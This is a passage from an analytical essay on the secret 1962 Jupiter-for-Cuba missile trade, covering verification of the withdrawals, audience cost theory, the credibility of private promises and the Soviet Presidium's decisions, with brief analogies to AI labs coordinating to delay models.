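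Khrushchev then tried to get the promise in writing. His private *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), also dated 28 October, repeated what Dobrynin had reported about the four to five months, the use of Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin as the channel, and the need for confidentiality. Khrushchev said he had left Turkey out of his public message because the president wanted him to. But he added that his proposals in that message "took into account the fact that you had agreed to resolve" the matter of the Turkish bases. This put in writing the link between Cuba and Turkey that the Americans had tried to avoid.

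Dobrynin delivered the unsigned letter on the evening of 29 October. Robert Kennedy read it twice and said nothing about it. He consulted Rusk and Thompson, called Dobrynin back the next afternoon, and asked him to take the letter away. The meeting lasted about fifteen minutes.

Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the president confirmed the "understanding" and would carry it out in the time already mentioned, according to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962). But the president would not exchange letters about it, however confidential, because nobody could know where and when they might surface. Robert Kennedy said such a document could do "irreparable harm to my political career in the future". He admitted that the Soviets might be asking for a written promise because they did not trust an oral one.

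In place of a document, he offered his word. He told Dobrynin to ask Rusk or Thompson if he had doubts, and reminded him that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw American troops from Thailand. That promise had followed a private appeal from Khrushchev in June 1962, which Bolshakov had carried. So the Bolshakov channel had done some good after all. (Why the Soviets might believe an unwritten promise is a subject for the next section.)

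Kennedy again gives the opposite account of the main point in his record of this meeting, the Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962). He writes that he told Dobrynin there never could be "any kind of a deal" over the Turkish bases, and that Dobrynin said he understood. Yet most of the details match. In both accounts, Dobrynin asks whether the president personally stood behind what Kennedy had said. Both also name Rusk and Thompson and mention the period already discussed. Kennedy writes that he expected to work out a satisfactory solution with NATO "within the next four or five months".

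Kennedy recorded another argument against the letter. If the president had to answer it, he would have to write something the Soviets would not like. A written reply would presumably have denied the deal, so Khrushchev was better off without one. Dobrynin seems to have reached a similar conclusion. He took the letter back before he had instructions from Moscow, because he thought refusing would only weaken what Kennedy had just confirmed aloud.

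Taking the letter back removed it from Washington, but Moscow had its own copy. The letter was published in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and more than twenty years after Robert Kennedy's death.

### Checking the withdrawal from Cuba

Soviet officers in Cuba told U Thant that they had received Khrushchev's orders between one and three in the afternoon on 28 October and had begun dismantling at five. They expected to finish by 2 November at the latest. The State Department's *Telegram 1585 from USUN, November 1*, which summarizes what U Thant learned in Havana, also contains much less welcome news about inspection.

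Khrushchev had promised that the United Nations could verify the withdrawal, but he had not asked Castro. U Thant found Castro furious about this and "extremely bitter" that Khrushchev had announced the settlement without consulting him. Castro refused to allow any inspection on Cuban soil, even of what remained after the missiles had gone, and he objected to UN flights overhead. He did not object to the UN inspecting ships on the high seas. In *Circular telegram 807, October 31*, the State Department told American diplomats to urge other governments to threaten Cuba with a break in relations, or at least to protest strongly, but Castro did not change his mind.

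Each leader had now made a promise about a smaller ally's territory without that ally's consent. Kennedy could approach Turkey quietly over several months. But Khrushchev had made his promise in public, so Castro could refuse in public, and within days the Americans needed another way to check that the missiles were being removed.

The president had suspended reconnaissance flights on 30 October to help the UN's efforts, but six flights on 1 November photographed all the known medium-range missile sites. The Soviets had dismantled the sites or were doing so, and had apparently bulldozed the launch pads. According to the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, the photographs did not show where the missiles had gone.

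The Soviet negotiator Vasily Kuznetsov proposed that the Soviet Union provide photographs of the dismantling and a list of the ships carrying the missiles, and that American warships come alongside to look at and count the missiles. Washington accepted on 7 November. Nine Soviet ships were to carry the missiles home.

The inspections began badly. The Soviet ships did not keep to the agreed route, and the Navy had trouble finding them. "Don't wait -- go find them," ordered Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations. On 8 November the freighter *Volgoles* refused to uncover its cargo. An American ship signaled, "Show me your missiles, please. I must see them," and got the answer, "I cannot show U.S." Anderson advised against using force. The Navy sent the details to the American negotiators at the United Nations so that they could complain to Kuznetsov, and assigned two destroyers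 to follow the ship through the night. In the morning the freighter's crew rolled back the canvas from a missile. The crew of the *Labinsk*, by contrast, told the Americans, "All on deck. See for yourself."

The CIA's *Memorandum prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency, November 10* reported that by that afternoon all nine ships were on their way and the Navy had verified the deck cargo of seven. The sailors had mostly seen large cylinders under canvas or sealed covers. These checks were good evidence that missiles had left Cuba, but weaker evidence that all of them had. Kuznetsov said there had been 42, but on 30 October the American Joint Chiefs had estimated 48 medium-range missiles and at least 24 of intermediate range. Counting the missiles on the ships could confirm Kuznetsov's number but could not show that there had been no others, so the Americans had to rely on continued flights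 over Cuba to check for others.

On 31 October Anderson predicted that some missiles would stay in Cuba, that the Soviets would keep building sites under camouflage, and that Khrushchev would "hammer" for the removal of American missiles from Turkey. He plainly did not know that the president had already promised to remove them.

### The Il-28 bombers

While Soviet crews were taking the missile sites apart, others were still assembling Il-28 jet bombers. The photographs of 1 November showed one that appeared complete, five partly assembled and 21 in crates. The president's letter of 27 October had demanded that "all weapons systems in Cuba capable of offensive use" be made inoperable. The Americans said this covered bombers, but the Soviets said the planes were defensive and Cuba had a right to them. Anderson also wanted to add submarines to the list.

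The dispute came from the written, public part of the settlement. Robert Kennedy's oral promise was more precise because it covered one kind of missile in one country. Rival AI labs that promised each other to delay "dangerous" models would probably have the same trouble with that word as the negotiators had with "offensive" weapons.

Khrushchev gave way on the bombers in November, and the United States ended the blockade before they had left. On 3 December the Pentagon announced that the planes were on their way out, after a patrol aircraft had spotted some on the deck of the freighter *Okhotsk* (Realtime1960s, *Defense Department*). *Memorandum from the Head of the USSR Merchant Fleet* (Bakaev, 1962) reports the removal of 42 bombers, twelve of them on the *Okhotsk*. The crew of an American warship followed the freighter and asked its captain to open the crates for photographs, and he agreed.

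### Taking the Jupiters out of Turkey

Kennedy's side of the bargain took longer. The United States could not simply remove the Jupiters, because Turkey owned them (the warheads were American) and had accepted them under a formal agreement. It also had to give the Turks a reason unrelated to Cuba, so American officials told them that the United States was modernizing NATO's forces by replacing vulnerable land-based missiles with Polaris missiles on submarines in the Mediterranean. This explanation was true but incomplete, and it meant that Khrushchev had secured the removal of missiles that the United States was replacing with better ones.

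The United States also withdrew its thirty Jupiters from Italy. Dobrynin and Robert Kennedy had not discussed them, but removing them made the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous, according to the National Security Archive (2023). Italy's prime minister agreed in January 1963. Turkey's foreign minister announced his government's acceptance that month, but he later told the American ambassador that the military had the "final word", and the generals were unhappy. The defense minister wanted Turkish personnel on the submarines, but Washington refused.

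The American government had been planning to cut military aid to Turkey to $120 million. In March it sent General Robert Wood to talk to the Turkish general staff, with authority to discuss equipment worth up to $150 million but not to mention dollar figures. Washington also offered early delivery of fighter-bombers, a role for Turkish officers in targeting the Polaris missiles, and a submarine visit to the port of Izmir. After Wood's visit an American official wrote that there would be "no stalling" by the Turkish military. Washington, not Khrushchev, bore the expense of carrying out the secret promise, and the Turks did not know why the Americans were in such a hurry.

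Few of the Americans removing the missiles knew about the trade either. John McNaughton, the Defense Department lawyer in charge, later maintained that the removal had nothing to do with the missile crisis. McNamara recalled giving him the job and telling him not to ask why, because "I'm not going to tell you".

Crews began dismantling the missiles in Italy at the start of April and those in Turkey on 15 April, the day after the submarine *Sam Houston* arrived at Izmir. On 25 April, McNamara (1963) wrote in *Note from Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* that the last Jupiter in Turkey "came down yesterday". The last warhead was to fly out that Saturday, exactly six months after Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin the removal would take four to five months, so the Americans were about a month late.

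The State Department wanted as little publicity as possible, and told its embassies not to help the press photograph the dismantling. But they were also not to stop anyone from photographing the missiles on the road, because stopping them would make the operation look mysterious. Officials were hiding only the reason for the withdrawal, so they could let the Soviets and everyone else see the missiles go.

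| Part of the settlement | Public or secret | What people could see |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles leave Cuba | Public | Bulldozed sites from the air; missiles on the decks of ships |
| Il-28 bombers leave Cuba | Public, after a dispute | Crates on deck, opened for photographs |
| The United States does not invade Cuba | Public | Only that no invasion came |
| Jupiters leave Turkey | Promise secret, removal public | Missiles on trucks; a Polaris submarine at Izmir |
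| The Jupiters leave in exchange for the Soviet missiles | Secret | Nothing directly |

Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome in January 1963 and reported that "almost everyone" he spoke to believed there had been a Soviet-American agreement. Some of them pointed to the 1 April deadline for starting to remove the missiles, which seemed hard to explain if the United States was only replacing old ones. The Soviets needed a deadline to judge whether Kennedy was keeping his promise, but it also made some Italians suspect a deal.

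## Why a concession can cost less in private and be believed less

Anyone in Turkey could watch the Jupiter missiles leave, but hardly anyone knew Kennedy had traded them away, so hardly anyone could punish him for it. Secrecy protected him from an audience cost, the penalty a leader suffers when supporters, allies or investors see the leader back down. But it also made his promise harder to believe, because a leader who risks nothing by making a promise can just as easily make a false one. Political scientists have studied both problems, but mostly for threats rather than concessions, so their theories need some adjustment to fit the trade over Turkey.

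### Fearon's theory

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) introduced the idea of audience costs to political science. It models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on and is separate from the loss of whatever he concedes. A leader who gives up a province loses it whether he does so on the first day or the last, but if he makes threats and moves troops in the meantime, he also incurs an audience cost for backing down.

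In Fearon's model, audience costs are useful to a leader. A leader who is bluffing will hesitate to make public threats, because he will incur those costs when he backs down. The opponent therefore learns something from a public threat about how willing the leader is to fight. Threats can also lock a leader in, by making retreat so damaging that he would now rather fight. If both leaders lock themselves in before either has learned enough about the other, they can end up in a war that neither wanted.

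Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, sets out five premises behind this result:

1. Backing down costs a leader something beyond the thing conceded.
2. The extra cost grows as the crisis escalates.
3. It can grow so large that the leader prefers war to a concession.
4. The leader has no other way to coerce the opponent.
5. Putting pressure on the opponent does not make it costlier for the opponent to give way.

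Fearon did not model why audiences would punish a leader for backing down, though he suggested that the leader's political opponents would deplore the loss of credibility or honor. Slantchev points out that theorists have found it quite hard to explain why audiences acting in their own interests would do so.

The theory also applies to leaders who want to back down. By the evening of 27 October, Kennedy had been in a public confrontation for five days. If Fearon is right, each of those days had made a visible retreat more politically damaging and so increased the value of a secret one. The original model does not include secret retreats because its leaders cannot communicate privately.

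### Do audiences punish leaders who back down?

The first direct evidence came from survey experiments. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, described an imaginary crisis, in which one country had invaded its neighbor, to more than 1,000 American adults. They were randomly assigned to read either that the president had stayed out or that the president had threatened to use force and then backed down. American troops did not fight in either version, so the difference in approval measured the effect of the empty threat. About half of the people who read about the empty threat disapproved of the president, compared with about a third of the others, a gap of 16 percentage points. The gap was larger if the president had also made a show of force. People who disapproved tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility or general incompetence.

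The last of these reasons complicates the experiment. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that people who read that a president backed down guess why, and many conclude that the president is incompetent. In the survey experiment it describes, apparent incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistent behavior did. Earlier experiments also mostly surveyed citizens of the country making the threat, who are the wrong people to ask if the aim is to find out whether threats are credible. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) instead examines how the public in the threatened country sees these costs.

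The historical evidence for the theory is weaker. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched international crises since 1945 for leaders whose publics punished them for an empty threat. They found hardly any, even though they deliberately chose cases that should have suited the theory. In the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain and France gave Egypt an ultimatum, attacked, and stopped within days under American pressure. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, had failed to carry out about as unambiguous a threat as a democracy ever makes, yet 53% of the British public agreed with his handling of the situation in a poll taken days after the ceasefire.

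Snyder and Borghard offer four explanations. Leaders avoid clear commitments and leave themselves loopholes. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier threat. They also care about national honor, whether or not anyone has made a threat. And the foreign leaders being threatened rarely think about the other side's domestic politics in the way the theory requires.

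Kennedy's case gives the theory some support, but not much. He had warned in September that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviets put offensive missiles in Cuba, which left him many possible responses. Seventy percent of Americans already wanted tougher action against Castro, though not war. In a conversation Kennedy secretly recorded on 23 October, his brother told him he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and Kennedy agreed. But they feared looking weak about missiles in Cuba, and neither man tied that fear to failing to carry out a threat.

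The Jupiters involved a different audience, the NATO allies. On 27 October Bundy told the president that there were "two different audiences here", meaning the Soviets and the allies, and warned of "real trouble" if Washington sounded to its allies as if it wanted a trade. But Robert Kennedy thought the man in the street might find the Soviet offer very reasonable. Snyder and Borghard conclude that the president was willing to trade the missiles but wanted to do it privately so that allies would not see him as an unreliable protector. They count only domestic punishment for an unfulfilled threat as an audience cost. The secret promise avoided very little of that, but it avoided a lot of audience cost in the broader sense used here, which includes allies.

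The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached an even more skeptical conclusion in a 2012 article, *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis*. As Slantchev summarizes it, Trachtenberg holds that democratic leaders avoid commitments they can't back out of, that opponents ignore such commitments when leaders do make them, and that other factors better explain how crises end. Slantchev replies that the first two claims are hard to reconcile, since leaders would have little reason to avoid commitments that opponents ignore. He also finds counterexamples in Trachtenberg's own cases. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign minister stirred up nationalist feeling with his threats, and his government then suffered heavily for accepting what the public saw as a humiliation.

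In *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, Gartzke and Lupu (2012) are ambivalent about audience cost theory but doubt that case histories can settle whether it is right. One difficulty is that if audience costs are high, sensible leaders will not make threats they might have to abandon, so historians will find few examples of leaders being punished for abandoning them.

Slantchev's reply matters most for the trade over Turkey. The argument for a secret concession requires only an audience that could hurt the leader and would dislike the concession for any reason, even if voters don't mind inconsistency. Kennedy's behavior is good evidence that he believed such an audience existed, but weaker evidence that it would have done what he feared, since leaders can often explain away an unpopular decision. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, whose experiments Snyder and Borghard describe, found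 that audience costs "shrink dramatically" when a president can shape how the public sees the crisis, for instance by citing new information.

### Why private pressure can work

Fearon's fifth premise, that pressure does not make it harder for the opponent to give way, seems doubtful in a crisis like that of 1962. Khrushchev also had to face colleagues and allies, and a public threat makes giving in more humiliating. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) therefore uses a bargaining game in which both the leader who makes a threat and the leader who receives it have domestic audiences. In this game, a private threat is less credible than a public one but can be just as effective at making the other side give way.

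Some invented numbers show how this is possible. Suppose a leader loses 10 if he ignores a real threat and nothing if he ignores a bluff. He loses 3 if he gives way in private and 8 if he gives way in public. He thinks there is a 90% chance that a public threat is real, but only a 50% chance that a private one is.

- If the threat is public, ignoring it has an expected cost of 9. Giving way costs 8, so he gives way.
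- If the threat is private, ignoring it has an expected cost of 5. Giving way costs 3, so he gives way again.

The private threat is much less believable, but giving in to it does much less harm to the side that backs down. Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the dispute over Alaska's boundary.

The argument assumes that the threatened leader can give way without his audience noticing. Khrushchev could not, because Kennedy had announced on television that the missiles were there and demanded their removal. But Kennedy also faced a demand, over Turkey, which the Soviets broadcast on 27 October. According to Snyder and Borghard, Khrushchev's foreign policy assistant Oleg Troyanovsky recalled that "it never occurred to anyone" in Moscow that broadcasting it would make things harder for the White House. Kennedy recovered some of the advantages of secrecy by answering the demand in private.

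### What secrecy is worth

To see when a private concession is the better choice, suppose a leader can settle a dispute by giving something up. The settlement is worth V to him, and what he gives up is worth c. If he concedes in public, he also incurs an audience cost, a. If he concedes in private, the concession leaks with probability q, and a leak brings both the audience cost and an extra penalty, k, for having hidden the deal. Having no settlement is worth 0.

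- Public concession: V − c − a
- Private concession: V − c − q(a + k)

Let V = 10, c = 3, a = 9, k = 5 and q = 0.2. The public concession is worth 10 − 3 − 9 = −2, so the leader would rather have no deal. The private one is worth 10 − 3 − 0.2 × 14 = 4.2, so secrecy alone is enough to make him accept the same settlement.

The private deal is better than both alternatives only if the probability of a leak, q, is below 50%. It beats having no deal when V − c is greater than q(a + k), so q must be below (V − c)/(a + k), which here is 7/14, or 50%. It beats a public deal when a is greater than q(a + k), so q must be below a/(a + k), which here is 9/14, or about 64%.

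| Chance of a leak | Value of the private deal | Leader's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | Private deal |
| 20% | 4.2 | Private deal |
| 50% | 0 | Private deal or no deal |
| 60% | −1.4 | No deal |
| 70% | −2.8 | No deal |

Between 50% and 64%, the leader would rather concede in private than in public, but would prefer not to concede at all. So in this example, a private concession stops being worthwhile at 50%.

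The threshold is much lower if the audience is less hostile. With an audience cost of 2 instead of 9, the public deal is worth 5, and the private deal beats it only if the chance of a leak is below 2/7, or about 29%. A leader whose supporters would hardly mind a concession has little reason to risk being caught hiding one. If there were no extra penalty for concealment (k = 0), the private deal could never be worse than the public one, so the choice depends largely on how angry people would get about the hiding itself.

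Kennedy's numbers are unknown, but c was small because the Jupiters had little military value, and V must have been large because it included avoiding a nuclear war. In the example, the leader would accept even a public deal once V is above 12, and secrecy only reduces the leader's losses from it. Kennedy may have been in that position, since his reluctance to attack Cuba over "useless missiles" suggests that he might have traded openly if he had to.

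The value of a settlement also depends on how long it will last. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), which estimates audience costs from a model of how disputes unfold over time, notes that a country may accept a relatively large audience cost today only if it expects a stable peace afterward. The chance that a secret concession will leak also grows with time and with the number of people who know about it.

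### Why a private offer is hard to believe

The example leaves out the rival, who has to believe the offer before it is worth anything. Private promises are close to what game theorists call cheap talk, messages that the sender loses nothing by sending. A leader can make the same promise in private whether he means to keep it or break it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how little such a message ought to move the rival. It gives the chance that the person making an offer is sincere as:

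P(sincere | offer) = P(offer | sincere) × P(sincere) / [P(offer | sincere) × P(sincere) + P(offer | bluffer) × P(bluffer)]

Suppose the rival initially sees a 40% chance that the leader is sincere. A sincere leader would make a private offer 90% of the time, and a bluffer would make one 80% of the time, since he loses almost nothing by making it and it might get the rival to relax. After hearing the offer, the rival should raise his estimate only slightly, from 40% to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.48), or about 43%.

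Now suppose the offer is public. Fewer leaders of either kind would make it, say 30% of the sincere ones and 5% of the bluffers. The rival's estimate rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.03), or 80%. The public offer is more convincing because sincere leaders are six times as likely as bluffers to make it, but only slightly more likely to make the private one.

A public offer of this sort is a costly signal, an act whose consequences would deter an insincere party. But the audience cost of conceding can't be the only reason the offer is credible, because a sincere leader bears that cost too. A bluffer will also be seen breaking his promise, and voters punish leaders for breaking public promises of restraint as well as for backing away from threats. If nobody could tell whether a leader had kept his promise, making it in public would be much weaker evidence of sincerity.

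States that want to reassure a rival also have a different reason to lie from the states in Fearon's theory. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains that in coercive bargaining, states exaggerate how far apart their goals are to get better terms, so a bluffer pretends to be more willing to fight than he is. When states instead try to avoid a conflict by showing that their goals are compatible, a bluffer pretends to be more willing to cooperate. Robert Kennedy had to coerce and reassure in the same conversation on 27 October, and it is hard to sound dangerous and trustworthy at once. Labs trying to slow a capability race would mostly face the problem of reassurance.

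One reason to believe a private message is that the sender will want to be believed again. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) summarizes the political scientist Anne Sartori's version of this argument, in which the need to maintain a reputation in bargaining makes threats more credible. The same reasoning applies to promises. Robert Kennedy appealed to such a reputation when he reminded Dobrynin that the president had kept his oral promise about Thailand. Reputation lends credibility only if the parties expect to deal with each other again and can tell afterward who was honest.

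### The threat of exposure

Secrecy itself may give an enemy a better reason to believe a concession. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argues that if people at home would punish a leader for secretly reassuring an enemy, the enemy can hurt him by revealing the reassurance. The leader also creates what Yarhi-Milo calls "autonomous risk", a danger he can no longer control. An enemy who understands this can see that the leader took a risk by sending the private message.

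In the Bayesian example, this would discourage bluffers. A bluffer plans to break his promise, so he has to expect an angry rival who could reveal a damaging secret. If only 20% of bluffers will now risk a private offer, while sincere leaders still make one 90% of the time, the rival's estimate that the leader is sincere rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or 75%, after hearing an offer. That is nearly as high as after a public offer, and many more sincere leaders are willing to make a private one.

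Once the other side has done its part, a leader can save c by breaking his secret promise. But the rival is then more likely to reveal the secret, and the leader loses a + k if it comes out. The threat of exposure is enough to enforce the promise if breaking it raises the chance of exposure by more than c/(a + k). With the earlier payoff numbers, that is 3/14, or about 21 percentage points. If the chance of a leak is 20% when he keeps his word, it would have to be above about 41% when he breaks it. This assumes that his audience would be equally angry either way, although some of them might forgive a secret promise he never carried out.

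The larger a + k is, the more dangerous a secret deal is for the leader, but the more his rival can trust him. A leader with nothing to fear at home can make private promises quite safely, so his rival should put less faith in them. Yarhi-Milo therefore expects secret reassurance from leaders who face significant domestic opposition.

This works only if the rival knows that exposure would hurt the leader who made the concession, people would believe the rival if he revealed the deal, and he would not suffer more from revealing it than he gained. Yarhi-Milo tests the theory on two cases: Richard Nixon's secret assurances to Chinese leaders in 1972, and the secret talks between Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization that produced the first Oslo accord in 1993. Both led to better relations or an agreement, at least for a time, so they can show the mechanism at work but offer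 little evidence of how often private reassurance fails.

In 1962 Khrushchev had a hold of this kind, but a weak one. Robert Kennedy had shown the Soviets how much exposure would hurt him, but he had also avoided putting anything in writing by returning Khrushchev's letter. Without an American document, a Soviet announcement would have set Khrushchev's word against the president's, when few Americans were inclined to believe Khrushchev about missiles. The Soviets might also have lost the removal of the Jupiters if they had talked before it happened, since the Americans who agreed on the promise meant it to lapse on disclosure. So the Soviets had good reason to keep quiet as long as Kennedy seemed to be keeping his word, and exposure was useful to them mainly as revenge if he broke it.

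Khrushchev probably needed little convincing, though, since he already meant to give way when he heard of the promise. Kennedy also had little reason to cheat, because he wanted the Jupiters gone anyway, and a promise is easier to believe when keeping it requires little sacrifice. The trade over Turkey is therefore poor evidence that a private promise can persuade a rival to do something he would otherwise refuse. A lab that privately promised to delay its best model would be giving up much more than fifteen fragile missiles, and it would have the same reason as Robert Kennedy to leave its rival without proof.

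### Osgood's steps and the moves of 1963

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed a different answer to distrust in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side in the Cold War would begin taking small conciliatory steps without waiting for an agreement. It would announce each step in advance, carry it out on schedule, and invite but not require the other side to respond in kind. The steps would be easy to check and too small to endanger the side taking them. If the other side reciprocated, the steps would get larger. If it tried to take advantage, the first side would respond firmly and then return to conciliation. Osgood called the scheme GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

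The scheme reduces the audience cost by keeping each concession small, so it does not need to hide them. It counters disbelief through repetition. Suppose the rival starts with a 40% estimate that the leader is sincere, and that a sincere leader would carry out each small step 90% of the time and a bluffer 60% of the time. One step raises the estimate to 50%, and four raise it to about 77%, nearly matching the public offer in the earlier example. This arithmetic treats each step as independent evidence, but a patient bluffer might carry out all the small steps and cheat when a later step required a large sacrifice.

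The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought Kennedy had come close to testing the idea. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) he examined a series of public moves that began on 10 June 1963 with Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University in Washington. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Within days Khrushchev welcomed it and said he had ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. At the United Nations, the Soviets stopped objecting to sending observers to Yemen, and the Americans stopped objecting to full status for Hungary's delegation. The two governments agreed on the hotline on 20 June, and on 5 August they signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

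Here the two governments reassured each other by acting openly. Each could see what the other had done, and each had told its own public that relations were improving, which would have made a sudden return to hostility awkward to explain. *Costly Concealment* (2022) gives a more formal reason to take such behavior seriously. In its model, states can reassure each other simply by keeping up a cooperative public story, because it is costly for a hostile state to do so while secretly planning the opposite. Kennedy's domestic audience did not punish him much for the test ban treaty, which the Senate approved by 80 votes to 19.

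Etzioni acknowledged that the moves gave up little of military value and were an incomplete test of the theory. The exchanges slowed in the autumn, and Kennedy's assassination in November ended the experiment early. The idea of starting small persists in Freeman's (2025) *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations*, which recommends that the United States and China begin with steps that require little sacrifice, to show that their intentions are benign.

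Kennedy could hardly have used Osgood's method on 27 October 1962, because it needs weeks or months and he thought he had about a day. A private promise can settle a specific dispute overnight, while public steps build trust slowly and are better suited to rivals who expect to go on competing for years. Private promises and public steps may work better together. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down less than seven weeks before the speech at American University, so when Khrushchev decided how to respond to Kennedy's public gestures, he already knew that Kennedy had kept a secret promise.

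## What the secret trade achieved and what hiding it cost

Robert Kennedy promised to remove the Jupiters on the evening of 27 October 1962, and by the next morning in Washington Khrushchev had agreed to take his missiles out of Cuba. The promise may not have been the reason, because notes from the Soviet leaders' meetings suggest that Khrushchev had decided to withdraw before he and his colleagues discussed the promise. If so, the trade achieved less than people often suppose. The effort to hide it still harmed several people and governments.

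### What the Soviet leaders had already decided

Vladimir Malin, a party official, took brief notes at meetings of the Presidium, the top Communist Party committee, which governed the Soviet Union. Thomas Blanton, writing for the Cold War International History Project (2024), considers the notes about as close as historians will get to a Soviet version of Kennedy's secret tapes. Fursenko and Naftali built their account of Moscow's decisions around the notes.

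On 25 October, two days before Robert Kennedy's promise, Khrushchev proposed dismantling the missiles. "Perhaps this will need to be done," he said, according to a second note-taker's record, Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962). "This is not capitulation on our part." He thought he might be able to leave some of the missiles in Cuba. He also assured his colleagues, with a joke, that Kennedy was the frightened one. Malin's own version, Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), gives the terms more plainly. The Americans would promise "not to touch Cuba", and the Soviets would dismantle the missiles and let UN inspectors check. The other Presidium members agreed.

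Two days later Khrushchev increased his demands. He now thought the Americans would probably not invade, though he said nobody could guarantee it. If the Soviet Union also got rid of the American bases in Turkey and Pakistan, he said, "then we will end up victorious", according to Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962). He left Pakistan out of the letter that Moscow radio broadcast that day.

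*Presidium Protocol 63* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1962) contains notes of two sessions held on 28 October. In the first, Khrushchev said he had ordered a retaliatory strike in case of an American attack, and then said, "We agree to dismantle the missile installations." He dictated his letter to Kennedy, another to Castro, and a telegram to the Soviet ambassador in Havana. Dobrynin's report of his talk with Robert Kennedy appears only in the notes of the second session.

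| Presidium session | What Khrushchev proposed | Turkey in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October | Dismantle the missiles if the United States leaves Cuba alone | Not mentioned |
| 27 October | The same, with a higher price | He adds American bases in Turkey and Pakistan |
| 28 October, first session | Dismantle the missiles | Not mentioned |
| 28 October, second session | Show U Thant that the dismantling is under way | Dobrynin's report of Robert Kennedy's offer |

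Malin wrote down what people discussed but not when each telegram arrived, so Khrushchev could in principle have read Dobrynin's cable before the first session. But Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin met at about 2:45 a.m. Moscow time, and Dobrynin then had to write his report and have it enciphered. Feklisov's cable, sent the night before, had taken most of a day to reach anyone who mattered, and Dobrynin's was quite plausibly late too. The foreign minister, the defense minister and three senior officers attended the first session but are not listed for the second, so fewer people seem to have heard about Turkey.

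Some writers still give Dobrynin's report the credit. A review essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the report "had the desired result", mainly because it persuaded Khrushchev that the president was under irresistible military pressure. Lebow and Stein, whose commentary the National Security Archive reprints, think threats alone might have failed. In their view, the offer on Turkey gave Khrushchev a positive reason to withdraw and made withdrawing less painful. They published this in 1994, three years before Fursenko and Naftali's book brought Malin's notes into the debate.

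Craig and Radchenko (2018), who had the notes, reached a different conclusion in *MAD, not Marx*. They write that Khrushchev was already willing to settle without Turkey, and that each side was by then "ready to offer more than the other was demanding". Their account fits the evidence better. The promise may still have helped Khrushchev to leave Turkey out of his public reply and out of the November quarrels over bombers and inspections. Sorensen remembered President Kennedy thinking it would help Khrushchev to be able to tell his colleagues about the Jupiters. Kennedy had no way of knowing what the Presidium had decided, so the offer was a sensible precaution even if it proved unnecessary.

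### Fear of invasion, the U-2 and Castro's letter

The American pledge not to invade Cuba best explains the terms of the settlement, because Khrushchev had been willing to accept it since 25 October and Kennedy offered it in his letter of 27 October. The pledge does not explain why Khrushchev dropped his public demand about the missiles in Turkey within a day of making it, or why he was in such a hurry that he answered by radio.

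Khrushchev gave his own explanation on 30 October to Antonín Novotný, the leader of Czechoslovakia. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962), he says that Castro had written to warn of an American attack within 24 hours, that Moscow could not be sure Castro was wrong, and that "it was necessary to act quickly". Castro had written that an attack was almost imminent within 24 to 72 hours, and had urged the Soviet Union to strike first with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded to occupy the island. Khrushchev left out that condition and told Novotný that Castro wanted the Soviets to start an atomic war, and that "we were completely aghast".

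In his later taped memoirs, excerpted in Time's *Khrushchev's Secret Tapes*, Khrushchev adds that Soviet intelligence also considered an invasion probably unavoidable unless he and Kennedy agreed quickly. So there is good evidence that he hurried because he feared an invasion. Castro's letter seems to have sharpened that fear, and its recommendation of nuclear war was another strong reason to end the crisis quickly.

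There is less evidence about the U-2. Khrushchev mentioned it to Novotný as a small triumph ("we have shot down one U-2 aircraft with our missiles"), not as a reason to retreat. He may have been more alarmed than he would admit to a visitor, since the loss of the plane could easily have led to the American attack he feared. Robert Kennedy stressed this danger to Dobrynin, but his warning was in the report that the Presidium took up late.

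Craig and Radchenko treat all of these as parts of a single fear. They argue that Khrushchev had understood since the mid-1950s that nuclear war would be a catastrophe for everyone, and that once his own gamble had made one possible, he put avoiding it above everything else. His orders support their argument, since he told his commander in Cuba on both 22 and 25 October not to use nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission.

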